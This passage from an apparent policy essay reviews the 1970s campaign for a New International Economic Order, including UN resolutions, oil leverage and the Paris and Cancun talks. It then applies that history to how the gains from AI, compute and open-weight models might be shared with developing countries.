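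Governments asked to renegotiate debts country by country, leading to cancellation, postponement, longer repayment or subsidised interest. These demands were milder than their reputation, since governments did not ask creditors to cancel all debt.

### A majority that could not collect

The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's *2229th Plenary Meeting* (1974), the president asked whether anyone objected, and nobody did. Delegates then took the floor to state their reservations.

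John Scali, the American ambassador, explained that the United States had kept quiet only because a last-minute objection would have deepened the divisions, and that it strongly disapproved of some provisions and had "in no sense endorsed them". He warned the majority that "the steamroller is not the vehicle" for solving such problems. The most difficult point was nationalisation. In 1962 the Assembly had agreed that a state taking over foreign property should pay appropriate compensation under national and international law. The new Declaration asserted the right to nationalise but left out the duty to pay. Scali replied that the resolution could not change the law.

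Other delegates described limits that had less to do with principle. West Germany's representative, Walter Gehlhoff, said that a democratic government could not pre-empt its own budget procedure and had no power over private loan contracts or shipping rates. Speaking for the European Economic Community, he also ruled out any automatic transfer of revenue from import duties or taxes. Sweden's delegate was much friendlier but still thought a specific link between export and import prices was technically unworkable. Even the Chinese delegate, who praised the documents as a victory, worried that the superpowers might take the word "interdependence" to mean that poor countries needed their permission.

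In December the Assembly did vote, on a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States that was meant to give the new order a firmer basis. The Charter passed by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions (UN General Assembly, 1974). The United States, Britain, West Germany, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg voted against it. France, Japan, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands were among those that abstained. A year later the Assembly voted 114 to 3 for a follow-up, the *U.N. General Assembly Resolution on the Implementation of the Charter* (1975), with the United States, Britain and West Germany opposed.

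Almost nine tenths of the countries taking part had voted for the Charter, but their vote made very little difference to the rest. Under the UN's founding treaty, the Assembly can set the UN's own budget but can only make recommendations on trade or investment. Some of the programme's supporters hoped to change this. Deccan Herald (2024) reports that some historians read the programme as a bid to give the Assembly power to make binding international law. The countries that opposed the Charter or abstained gave most of the West's foreign aid, housed most of the world's large companies and controlled the IMF. Changing the IMF's constitution took four fifths of its votes, and the United States had more than a fifth, so it could block any change on its own.

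So Chowdhury is right about which governments could refuse, but they did not refuse everything. The United States had paid more for coffee for years when it feared revolution in Latin America, and creditors eventually cancelled a good deal of poor countries' debt. Power explains how these governments could keep refusing, but explaining when they refused requires looking at what they stood to lose by doing so.

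### What oil could buy

For a short time, it looked hard for Western governments to refuse developing countries' demands. Between October 1973 and January 1974, oil exporters raised the price from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12, and Western governments badly wanted talks about energy. Algeria's president, Houari Boumédiène, responded by proposing a special session of the UN General Assembly on raw materials and development in general, which led to the 1974 resolutions.

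This leverage depended on how long the rich countries expected the trouble to last. Suppose a settlement with developing countries would cost them $30 billion, and each further year of expensive oil and uncertain supply would cost them $10 billion. If they expected five more bad years and thought a settlement would prevent them, settling would save $20 billion. If they expected only two, it would be cheaper to keep talking and wait.

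In 1974 nobody knew whether the existing economic system would survive. President Nixon had cut the dollar's link to gold three years earlier, inflation and recession had arrived together, and food and raw material prices were rising sharply. In *A Moment of Possibility*, a doctoral thesis using UN archives, Nicholls (2019) argues that this uncertainty made the New International Economic Order a serious option for the oil exporters too, because helping to build a new system was a sensible precaution if the old one might collapse.

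Western officials took a softer line at the Assembly's next special session on development, in September 1975. Nicholls reports that by then the CIA was treating the Group of 77 as a real power. The two sets of talks had also become linked, since a government that wanted oil on the agenda had to accept the other items too.

Oil exporters had enough money to finance at least one large scheme, the Common Fund. By the usual estimates, their surplus in 1974 was more than $60 billion, about ten times what UNCTAD wanted for the Fund. UNCTAD's staff planned on long-term loans from them. Gamani Corea recalled asking the Saudi oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, whether oil exporters would invest in the Fund. Yamani replied, "If there is security and an adequate return to investment, then why not?"

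That answer was a smaller promise than it seemed. Yamani was offering to invest, and only a fund that limited itself to stabilizing prices could hope to pay its investors. Much of the coalition wanted donations instead.

### Why the leverage faded

Oil was an awkward weapon because higher prices hurt the coalition's own members. The annual bill for a country importing ten million barrels rose from $30 million to nearly $120 million, and most of the Group of 77 bought oil. In the Programme of Action they nevertheless praised the price rise as "legitimate and perfectly justified", and a few pages later they described how higher energy, fertiliser and food prices were hurting the poorest of them.

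They had reasons to accept it. Some hoped to copy the oil exporters with their own commodities, and many expected help. By 1975 outsiders were already asking how long this could last. *On the Creation of a New International Economic Order*, written during the talks, notes that it had become customary to question the group's viability, particularly its ties with the oil exporters. At UNCTAD's Nairobi conference in 1976 the strain became public. Delegates from Burundi, Kenya and Yugoslavia called for support from developing countries "in a position to" give it, which could only mean the oil exporters, and Madagascar's foreign minister directly asked petroleum producers for a special fund for the poorest.

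The oil exporters gave large-scale aid and later helped the poorest countries pay their dues to the Common Fund, but they never made the big investment that UNCTAD had counted on. They put much of the surplus into Western banks and government bonds, and spent some of it on Western goods, including weapons. Measured in 1985 dollars, Saudi Arabia's arms purchases rose from about $1 billion in 1971–75 to $4.2 billion in 1976–80. Iran bought more than $10 billion worth in the later period.

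In Nicholls's reading, these purchases gave both sides power, because American manufacturers and the American balance of payments had come to depend on these customers. That is true but incomplete. An exporter with billions in New York and London would also have lost money in any crisis it helped cause there, so carrying out the threat became more expensive each year.

Meanwhile the emergency eased as the American recession ended in the spring of 1975, the dollar steadied for about two years, and the boom in raw materials collapsed. Nicholls thinks this calm did most to turn the oil exporters away from the programme, and rejects the suspicion that they had only wanted political cover for the price rise. They had spent time and money on the coalition, and Saudi officials had linked restraint on oil prices to progress in the talks with developing countries. Nicholls acknowledges that the argument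 is limited because there is no archival evidence of what would have happened if the crisis had continued.

Other writers doubt that the proposals ever had such a good chance. *The New International Economic Order, Interdependence, and Globalization* concludes, contrary to Nicholls, that most of them never came close to being implemented. The legal scholar Ingo Venzke, in *Possibilities of the Past*, finds the episode disappointing for anyone hoping to show that history could have gone otherwise. The record seems to support a position between these views and Nicholls's. With oil money, a larger Common Fund was achievable in 1975 or 1976, but it is much harder to see how that money would have produced new voting shares at the World Bank or a binding code for companies.

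### Paris, 1975–77

The Conference on International Economic Co-operation was the best chance the programme had. Western governments had wanted to discuss only energy, but the oil exporters insisted on adding raw materials, development and finance. Talks on the agenda broke down in April 1975, and the conference opened in Paris that December. To keep it manageable, 19 developing countries, including oil exporters, spoke for the whole Group of 77. The General Assembly would then consider any agreement.

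In February 1976, according to UN secretariat notes that Nicholls found in the archives, American officials estimated that the extraordinary financing developing countries needed would drop from $12 billion in 1975 to $7 billion in 1976. They argued that as rich countries recovered, demand for poor countries' exports would pick up and their deficits would shrink without special measures. Developing countries' delegates did not dispute the recovery, but answered that their problems were long-standing and would outlast it. They cited UNCTAD's forecast that their export prices would fall relative to import prices by 1.5 per cent a year over the decade.

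Developing countries had a strong case about debt, as the debt crises of the 1980s would show. But their case was about future problems, and it gave rich countries no reason to pay in 1976.

By the end of that year, a delegate was telling Diego Cordovez, a UN official who followed the talks, that positions had hardly moved since that round of meetings began. The organisers postponed the closing session by six months. On the last night, in June 1977, the delegates negotiated until seven in the morning. Kurt Waldheim, the UN Secretary-General, conceded that the conference had fallen short of the objectives governments had set.

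Nicholls describes the result as agreement that there had been no progress. That is a little harsh, because the rich countries promised a $1 billion programme for the poorest and accepted a common fund in principle. But $1 billion was a seventh of what American officials thought developing countries would have to find in 1976 alone. Western governments also failed to win a commitment on energy, and learnt that they could manage without one.

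### Cancun, 1981

A second oil shock followed the Iranian revolution and briefly revived the idea of a grand bargain. In December 1979 the General Assembly agreed to prepare "global negotiations" covering trade, energy, money and development in one forum. The plan stalled over procedure in 1980. The American, British and West German governments would not accept a central conference that might reopen IMF decisions, because their votes carried more weight in the IMF.

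To get past this, leaders of 22 countries, 14 of them developing, met in Cancun, Mexico, in October 1981. A commission led by Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, had recommended a small summit of this kind. President Reagan attended and was willing to discuss holding negotiations, on the conditions that existing agencies keep the final say in their own fields and that governments "should not seek to create new institutions". Chowdhury treats that last condition as the end of the programme. The leaders agreed that global negotiations would be desirable on terms acceptable to everyone, but the negotiations never began.

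By then the balance had shifted a long way. The banks that took in the oil exporters' deposits had lent much of the money to developing countries, often at interest rates that moved with the market. Interbank rates in London rose from about 6 per cent in 1976 to more than 16 per cent in 1981, as the US Federal Reserve fought inflation. If a country owed $1 billion at one point above that rate, its yearly interest would have risen from about $70 million to over $170 million while its export prices fell. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up its debt payments.

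Debtors now went to the IMF and the World Bank one at a time. A country that had demanded more votes in the IMF in 1974 might, ten years later, need the IMF's approval for its budget. Gilman describes the conditions on the new loans as based on the opposite of the 1974 diagnosis. The lenders blamed each country's own policies rather than an unfair world system, and asked for lower tariffs, privatisation and fewer industrial subsidies.

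### The case against the programme

Critics of the programme think rich countries had good reasons to say no, or that the coalition would have failed to reach a deal with anyone.

Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, argued in *Structural Conflict* (1985) that developing countries wanted control as much as money. Their governments were weak and exposed to shocks, so they preferred rules that let states allocate resources over rules that left allocation to markets. This made the conflict hard to settle with payments.

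The resolutions contain plenty to support this. A ban on new synthetics factories and a link between export and import prices would have put officials in charge of decisions that buyers and sellers make. Yet the same governments asked rich countries to remove tariffs, other trade barriers and restrictive business practices. Nicholls concludes that these governments thought the postwar order was not liberal enough. They seem to have wanted freer markets for what they sold and more control over what they bought. Rich countries that protected their own farmers were doing much the same.

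The British economist Peter Bauer, with Basil Yamey, raised a different objection, that the transfers would go to governments and not to the poor. Rulers could spend the money on prestige projects, arms or their supporters, and larger transfers would give people more reason to fight for control of the state. The wording of the resolutions partly supports this objection. The UN General Assembly measured inequality between countries, upheld each state's right to choose its own economic and social system, and asked for assistance "free of any political or military conditions". The text gave donors little basis for checking whether the money had reached the poor.

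What happened to coffee quotas in Brazil and Indonesia also fits Bauer's prediction, and oil revenue paid for many weapons. But blocking the programme did not keep money from such governments, because Western banks lent to them heavily in the same years, with less scrutiny than an aid agency would have applied. Bauer's objection is a good reason to specify who gets paid, but it explains the refusal less well, since Western delegates in 1974 talked about compensation, markets and budgets and hardly mentioned corrupt elites.

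Robert Rothstein's *Global Bargaining* (1979), a study of the commodity talks, and later work by Thomas Weiss and Amrita Narlikar trace the trouble to how the Group of 77 negotiated. The group needed a platform that all of its roughly 120 members could support, so it kept them together by adding each country's demand to the list. If a third of a coalition wants debt relief, a third wants higher coffee prices and a third wants technology, an offer of debt relief alone gives two thirds of the members nothing and loses them an ally for the rest of the negotiations. The coalition therefore turns down an offer that would have helped its poorest members. Narlikar sums up the group as good at "proposal-making and blocking" and poor at adjusting.

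Nicholls checked this against the documents and found the group more flexible than its critics suggest. In their 1976 platform, agreed at Manila, developing countries asked for the official debts of the least developed, landlocked and island states to be cancelled. Other hard-hit countries would at least suspend payments until they recovered, and middle-income countries worried about their credit ratings could opt out. Existing commodity organisations would decide whether to apply the new scheme. An UNCTAD study of 100 developing countries had found that 20 were net importers of the commodities in question, and the platform promised help with higher food prices.

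So the members could compromise with each other, but the critics have a point when they doubt that the members could then accept half of what they had agreed on from other governments. In March 1978 donor governments agreed at UNCTAD to a narrower demand, softer terms on old aid loans to poorer countries, while the comprehensive one was still stalled. Weiss argues that serious negotiation on debt became possible only after the Latin American governments had dropped their own claims.

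The evidence best supports the claim that powerful states blocked the programme on debt relief, votes and the company code. Creditors later did much of what developing countries had asked on debt, which suggests that the request was reasonable. The claim is weakest on commodity prices, where producers disagreed among themselves and friendly governments such as Sweden's thought the central mechanism would not work. Bargaining as a bloc probably lost the coalition some partial gains, but it doesn't explain why the United States, Britain and West Germany refused to let a UN conference interfere with the IMF. A more flexible coalition would have met the same refusal.

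### Leverage and time

None of these writers applies the episode to AI, so the following is inference. Developing countries can easily get General Assembly resolutions on AI adopted. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted, again without a vote, a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping them to build AI capacity. Like the Declaration fifty years earlier, it obliges nobody to pay. The Community's refusal in 1974 to transfer tax revenue automatically also suggests that governments might reject Yelizarova's suggestion that they send part of an AI tax abroad.

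Countries seeking a share of AI's gains need leverage that lasts longer than the negotiations. The oil exporters' threat was at its strongest for perhaps two years. The Paris conference failed after eighteen months, and the treaty for the Common Fund, the programme's main surviving institution, came into force more than fifteen years after the oil price rise. If a frontier AI state expects a shortage of chips, power or goodwill to be temporary, it can do what Western governments did and prolong the talks until the shortage ends.

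Leverage is also weak when using it hurts other poor countries. If a group of mineral exporters restricted supplies to chipmakers, the price of computing would rise for Kenyan and Bangladeshi firms too, and the group would soon be arguing about compensation. A later section covers what developing countries have to offer, but the timing can be built into almost any bargain.

A government that sells electricity to a 100-megawatt data centre could require 5 per cent of the centre's computing time for its universities, every month, for as long as the power contract runs. Neither side would have to trust the other for more than a few weeks, because either could stop supplying the other. By contrast, a ministry that hands over its archive of Swahili court records in return for a share of future revenue has nothing left to withhold when the payment falls due, because the company has already copied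 the files.

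## The view that AI is too different for the precedents to apply

All the explanations so far concern trade in goods, and AI may have too little in common with tin or coffee for any of them to apply. Farmers must grow a new coffee crop every year, whereas a company can copy a trained model at almost no cost and offer it anywhere. Poorer countries might therefore get AI without any institution to share it. By July 2026 more than a billion people were using conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt the models.

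The bargaining looks different too. Developing countries sold commodities and wanted high prices, but they mostly buy AI and gain when it gets cheaper. AI profits go to a few companies, whose boards can promise to share them without needing agreement among 56 delegations or a vote in Congress. And if AI makes the world much richer, rich countries might be able to transform poorer ones at little cost to themselves.

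In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) recall that Volvo left its patent on the three-point seat belt open in 1959, so other carmakers could copy the design without paying, and it spread around the world. They also describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Both inventions were easy to copy once seen, so whether others could copy them depended on the owner. The owners of the best AI models can likewise publish them, sell access to them or withhold them.

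### Who uses AI, and for what

Microsoft (2026) estimates that 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used AI in the first quarter of 2026, against 15.4 per cent in the Global South, and that the gap was still widening. The method, from *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), starts with anonymised data from Microsoft's own products in 147 economies and adjusts for how many people have computers and for use on phones. The estimates are therefore probably least certain in countries where most people go online by phone, including many of the poorest. But the paper finds a strong link between AI use and income, which a better measure would be unlikely to remove.

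The United Arab Emirates led Microsoft's ranking at 70.1 per cent, more than double the American figure of 31.3 per cent, although American companies build most of the leading models. This comparison favours the market view, since people can evidently use AI heavily in a country that hosts few of its developers, at least if the country is rich. But Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use AI. It also finds low use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, even after allowing for income and internet access, because AI developers have little text in the countries' main languages to train on.

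The number of users is also a poor measure of what they gain. About one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, according to the United Nations panel, and these could be valuable where doctors are scarce. But medical AI helps most when somebody can treat the patient afterwards. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, and saved the sight of thousands because an existing care network followed up on the results.

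The panel also describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. During mathematics practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave hints did 127 per cent better. On a later test, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The tutoring system reduced this harm.

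The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) accepts part of the market view. It advises developing countries that they need not build giant general-purpose models, but warns that governments must adapt imported AI tools to local languages, institutions and data. Some of the most useful tools may be cheap services that work by text message or on a basic phone.

The journalist Maria Ressa, co-chair of the panel, warned at the launch of the UN report that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits" (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). That seems too strong, since commercial competition has already brought AI to many people who find it useful. An international body that handed out chatbot subscriptions would probably be redundant in most middle-income countries. The poorest countries need electricity,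 internet connections, language data and trained nurses and teachers more than subscriptions, and companies have little reason to provide these to people who can't pay.

### Computing power crosses borders, with permission

Poorer countries have very few data centres, but that may matter less than it seems. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of a 2025 report on digital progress, describes computing power as "highly tradable across borders". A company in Accra does not need a data centre in Ghana if it can rent chips in Virginia.

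| Country group | Share of capacity in data centres that rent out space, June 2025 | Share of US cloud computing exports, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 77% | 84% |
| Upper-middle-income | 18% | 14% |
| Lower-middle-income | 5% | 2% |
| Low-income | under 0.1% | 0% |

If renting computing power made up for a lack of data centres, poorer countries should have a larger share of cloud purchases than of data centres, but their share is smaller. The comparison is rough, because the two columns cover different years and the second leaves out Chinese cloud companies, which have been gaining customers in East Asia. But the United States accounts for about 87 per cent of the world's cloud exports, so the omission is unlikely to reverse the result. The World Bank attributes the result mostly to weak local demand, poor connections and a lack of people who know how to use cloud services. Suppliers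 are not refusing to sell to these countries, but the countries have few buyers.

Compute is technically easy to trade, but governments can decide who may buy it. Dennis and colleagues point out that the export controls of frontier AI states mainly limit the spread of advanced chips, which works against any plan to share them. Renting chips may not get around these controls. Dennis and colleagues also describe how cloud companies could classify what customers run on rented chips, to check that nobody is using them to train high-risk models, and a government could require such checks for every rental.

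Open weights remain the best evidence for the market view. Once a company has downloaded a model, the developer cannot take it back, and sensitive data can stay in the country. Running the model can be cheap if enough people share it. If a large model needs eight chips that rent for $2 an hour each, running it all year costs about $140,000. That is $28 each for 5,000 users, compared with the $216 that a year of moderate use of a leading model cost in early 2025. With only 200 users, it would be $700 each. The UN panel also warns that anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards, and governments may stop developers from publishing the most capable models for that reason.

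### Using AI and owning a share of it

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, not just to have the opportunity to use it. Even when everybody has access, some people may not benefit materially.

Suppose ten million people in one country pay $216 a year for AI, and each gets $1,000 worth of extra work or saved time from it. The country gains $10 billion, pays $2.16 billion to foreign companies and is $7.84 billion better off. Then suppose the competing companies merge or agree on prices, and a subscription rises to $800. Everyone still subscribes, because the service is worth more than it costs, but the country is now only $2 billion better off. Access is unchanged, but most of the gain now goes to the companies' shareholders.

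By this arithmetic, competition between companies matters more to a buying country than almost any sharing scheme. Free models help by limiting what other companies can charge. But the United Nations panel reports that a single company has 80 per cent or more of the market at several steps in making advanced chips, and that the three largest providers of paid access to AI models together have over 60 per cent. It warns that such concentration can let firms charge well above what competition would allow. If prices rose, a country that owned shares in the companies would get some of the money back.

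Some developing countries are sellers as well as buyers, because they export office work that AI can do. A call centre whose foreign clients switch to AI has the problem that jute growers had when buyers switched to synthetic fibres. The panel cites IMF findings that jobs in emerging and developing economies are less exposed to AI on average, but an average can hide heavy losses in the few countries that specialise in such office work.

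### Promises by companies, and a much larger total

Companies can make commitments without a treaty, so they avoid the obstacle that stopped the ITO. A contract may even be easier to enforce than a treaty, since a court can order a company to pay, whereas states have few ways to compel one another. But companies have shown little interest. Dennis and colleagues found in January 2025 that only OpenAI had a structure requiring it to pass on profits above a limit, and that it was reportedly planning to drop the limit to attract investors. Companies also need their government's cooperation for some kinds of sharing. They can send cash abroad, but they cannot donate advanced chips to a country barred by export controls.

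The argument that growth will make sharing cheap depends heavily on how much growth there is. The UN panel cites estimates ranging from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if AI automates nearly everything. A rich country with an income of $30 trillion would give away $210 billion a year if it gave 0.7 per cent of its income.

| Extra income from AI | Yearly gift | Gift as share of the extra income |
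|---|---|---|
| 1% ($300 billion) | $212 billion | 71% |
| 7% ($2.1 trillion) | $225 billion | 11% |
| Tenfold output ($270 trillion) | $2.1 trillion | 0.8% |

In the last row, the gift is almost painless for the country as a whole. But in the scenario the panel describes, real wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from about 60 per cent towards zero. Most voters live on wages, so they would want the money for themselves when their country could best afford to send it abroad. A government could satisfy both voters and the recipients abroad by taxing the owners of AI heavily enough, but voters would probably have to be sure of their own share first.

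Past growth gives no reason to expect countries to become more generous automatically as they get richer. Rich countries have become far richer since the United Nations adopted its 0.7 per cent aid target in 1970, but most still miss it.

### Compute compared with a commodity

The commodity schemes are the precedent that AI's differences damage most. Comparing compute with the goods UNCTAD tried to manage shows why.

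| Feature | Tin, coffee and rubber | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Can it be stored? | Tin keeps for decades, coffee beans for a few years | An hour of chip time that nobody uses is lost; chips keep, but age |
| How fast does it lose value? | Slowly, though its price can fall | Quickly, as better chips arrive |
| Who controls supply? | Many countries, and new ones can enter | A few companies in a few countries |
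| How easily is it replaced? | By plastics, synthetics or another country's crop | Nothing replaces chips, but better methods reduce how many a task needs |
| Who can cut it off? | A seller can refuse the next shipment | The owner, or its government, can end a rental at any time |

A buffer stock of chips would fail even faster than the tin stock did. The manager of the tin stock could hope that the price would recover, but if the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, chips that cost $1 billion are worth $343 million after three years.

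New suppliers would find it harder to enter the market for advanced chips than the markets for tin or coffee, where agreements suffered when outsiders such as Brazil and Viet Nam expanded production. A new chipmaker would need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, a factory to rival those of Taiwan's TSMC, and software to compete with Nvidia's, which developers already know. An agreement to hold up the price of compute might last much longer than the one for tin. But poorer countries would be paying the higher price, so they have no reason to want such an agreement.

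Losing supply is a bigger risk for buyers of compute than a change in price. A factory can store a few months' tin in case of an embargo, but a hospital that runs its records on rented computing cannot stockpile compute. The hospital could sign with two suppliers in different countries, or keep a smaller open-weight model on its own machines. The UN panel similarly recommends wider access to compute and regional investment, partly to reduce the coercive power that comes from being able to withdraw compute.

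### Which lessons carry over

A lesson carries over if the conditions that produced it still hold. Price support failed for reasons specific to crops and metals, and most of those reasons don't apply to compute. The lesson about consent does carry over. The ITO's charter stalled because it needed a legislature's approval and its opponents could join forces, and neither condition depended on what the charter covered. An American bill to give away compute would go through the same committees, with export-control officials, chip companies and budget hawks in place of wool growers and exporters.

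The problem of enforcement also applies to AI, for similar reasons. States could promise money to the Common Fund's second account and not pay it, and they could do the same with an AI fund. The main exception is a private contract such as the Windfall Clause, although a legislature could still tax the profits before a company shared them.

One economic lesson may even reverse, because pooling saves more reliably with computing than with commodities. The Common Fund's expected saving was doubtful because commodities tended to slump together. Suppose universities in Lima, Nairobi and Suva, in Fiji, each need 1,000 chips for eight hours of the working day. They would need 3,000 chips if each had its own, but their working days barely overlap, so about 1,000 shared chips could serve all three. The World Bank notes that distance slows the response, so sharing suits training and data analysis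 better than live speech. It also would not settle who may cut off access to the chips.

### Choosing what to compare

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) uses precedents without claiming that AI is just like any of them. Microsoft invited experts on six institutions, including CERN, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the UN's civil aviation body, to draw lessons for AI. *Global Governance* concludes that it is more useful to ask which functions AI governance needs, and who has performed each one, than which institution is the best analogy. For access to technology, it looks to CERN, where members' payments depend on national income, and to the IAEA, which gives countries technical help as part of a bargain in which they accept nuclear safeguards.

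This is good advice, with two weaknesses. First, all six institutions survived, so comparing them cannot show which features separate success from failure. That would require including the ITO and the Common Fund as well. Second, the functions Microsoft lists are managing risks, setting standards, building scientific agreement and widening access to resources. The list leaves out moving money from rich countries to poor ones, which is the hardest part of benefit-sharing. The collection also uses the political scientist Robert Keohane's account, in which international institutions spread information, discourage rule-breaking and make cooperation easier. All members can gain from those functions, but a transfer requires some members to pay, so institutions that perform them well may be poor guides to whether states will agree to transfers.

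*Past Debates Over Satellite Broadcasting Hold Lessons for Dialogues on AI* (Schoemaker, 2026) uses a precedent much closer to AI than tin is. In the 1970s and 1980s, developing countries complained that a few states and companies controlled the world's satellites and news agencies, and called for a New World Information and Communication Order, mainly through UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. The Reagan administration, allied with American news agencies and broadcasters, attacked the plan as a threat to press freedom. The United States left UNESCO in 1984 and Britain in 1985. Information, like software, is easy to copy, but that did not determine who owned the satellites or set the rules.

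Schoemaker thinks the complaints were right but were made in the wrong forum. Powerful opponents could discredit and abandon a single intergovernmental body, but would find it harder to do this to a dense network of forums that included companies, experts and the public. The history of trade supports only part of this. GATT did survive the ITO, but it kept the tariff cuts that the United States wanted and lost most of what poorer countries had won at Havana. In 1980 the governments with the most weight in the IMF insisted on separate forums. A network of forums may therefore protect the parts of a programme that powerful states already like. Poorer countries would also have to staff every forum, and by UNCTAD's count 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, already take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

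## What frontier AI states would gain by sharing, and who would set the terms

In 1974 developing countries were mostly making requests, which other governments could refuse without losing much. Anyone who expects more from talks on sharing AI's gains has to explain what a frontier AI state would want in return. Dennis and colleagues think mutually beneficial bargains are possible. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are more doubtful. They think sharing has become part of the rivalry between the United States and China, as foreign aid often does, and will probably concentrate power further in those two countries.

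What frontier AI states would gain by sharing, and who would set the terms, seems to depend on the country they share with. A government with a large market or a good site for data centres has something to trade, but a poor country with few people online usually has little to offer and has to take the terms it can get.

### What sharing could buy

In the most ambitious trade, a country would get compute or AI systems in return for following common safety rules and helping to keep dangerous systems from spreading. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. All countries might gain if everyone followed the rules, but each has some reason to ignore them while the others comply. Cutting off benefits to countries that cheat could weaken that incentive.

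A frontier AI state might also pay another country to stay out of a race to build the most powerful systems. Suppose a country thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize worth $1 trillion, and competing would cost $60 billion. Competing is worth $40 billion to it on average, so a guaranteed $50 billion in cash would persuade it to stay out. If the leader instead shares technology that doubles the country's chance of winning, competing is worth $140 billion and the country will join the race. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology carries the same danger of drawing countries into a race.

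Neither deal offers much to the poorest countries, because both base what a country receives on what it might otherwise build. According to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, researchers and developers in Africa's 54 countries have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI (Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The agreement of these countries is still worth something, because a company might put a data centre there to escape another country's rules. Some of them may also find the terms too strict. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told a conference in Shanghai that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first need a chance to use the technology (Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

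The trade also requires leaders of frontier AI states to believe that AI is dangerous. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed concerns about AI's risks as a "hoax", according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News. If he means it, he has little reason to offer other countries anything in return for their safety rules.

Sales are a more dependable motive. A student who learns on a cheap American system may become a full-price customer, and a ministry that builds its records around one company's cloud will probably stay with it. Each frontier AI state wants its own companies to win these markets before the other's do. The motive is weakest in countries where people will be unable to pay for many years, and those countries need the most help.

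Sharing could also win allies. The United States needs foreign governments to enforce its controls on chips, because the supply chain runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. All four are rich, so sharing for this reason wouldn't bring much to developing countries either, though it might help those that could become smuggling routes.

Frontier AI states would benefit from some sharing even without a concession in return. The United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, because a collision in orbit would endanger its own satellites. Sharing AI that spots outbreaks early or blocks cyberattacks might protect frontier states in the same way. Of the motives for sharing, this one most favours the poorest countries, since disease tracking helps most where a health ministry has hardly any.

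### What developing countries can offer or withhold

At the UN's AI talks in July 2026, two coalitions of campaigners, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, complained that communities in the South supply the AI industry with critical minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid labour but have no say in it (*Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). Their governments might withhold roughly these same things.

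| What a country can offer or withhold | How long the leverage lasts |
|---|---|
| Minerals | Some years, until buyers open other mines or find substitutes |
| Electricity and sites | Strongest after a company has built, weaker as its chips age |
| Data | Until the company has copied it |
| Customers | As long as they can switch supplier, but small markets count for little |
| Votes in international bodies | A country can use them again each time, but each is worth little |
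| Compliance with safety rules | As long as a frontier AI state fears the danger |

Minerals currently give the most visible leverage. By July 2026 the Trump administration had signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals, partly to reduce its dependence on supplies under Chinese control, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Given the number of agreements, suppliers seem to have mostly bargained one at a time. Indonesia did well on its own by asking for factories instead of money. It banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and Chinese companies built smelters there to get the metal. But it has a very large share of the world's nickel, and few countries hold a similar position in any mineral.

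Control over electricity may give a host government more bargaining power than it appears to. A 100-megawatt data centre could hold about 71,000 of the $30,000 chips from the earlier example. At $2 an hour each, they would earn roughly $104 million a month. If the government cut the power for a month, it would lose perhaps $6 million in electricity sales at $80 a megawatt-hour. The owner would lose about eighteen times as much and could not move the building. Mining companies have long known this problem, because governments offer generous terms to attract investment, then ask for a better deal for themselves once the mine is built.

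The host's leverage is limited because the owner has to replace the chips every five years or so and can put the next set in another country. Investors also watch how a government treats earlier investors. The monthly share of computing time from the earlier example is therefore safer than a threat to cut the power. The government should ask for it before construction, while several sites are still competing and it can compare offers.

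Large markets are probably the most durable source of leverage, because customers pay again every month. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest India as a champion for other developing countries. India was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, and they describe it as the largest market open to the big technology companies. It could require local computing capacity or lower prices in exchange for access to its customers. It is less clear why India would bargain for Malawi as well as for itself. Smaller countries could negotiate as a region, as some already do on trade, but they would need to agree on what to ask for.

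Data is the weakest source of leverage over time because a country cannot withdraw an archive once it has been copied. Wiaterek and Snoeij find the same pattern in medicine. Countries usually fail to get a fair share of the products developed from genetic resources they supply to researchers, even though they have agreements that entitle them to benefits.

### Consent in Washington and Beijing

If a frontier AI state's leaders wanted a bargain, what they could deliver would depend on the form it took. In the United States, only Congress can authorise spending from the Treasury, but a president can change a good deal of export policy alone.

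| Form of sharing | What it needs in Washington | Who might block it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to buy advanced chips | A Commerce Department decision | Security officials, or Congress through a stricter law |
| Loans and guarantees for buyers | A federal lender working within limits that Congress sets | Members who dislike subsidising large companies |
| Free compute or cash | Money that Congress votes for | Members who want to spend it at home |
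| Part of a tax on AI companies | A tax law, and a decision to send revenue abroad | AI companies, and the same members |
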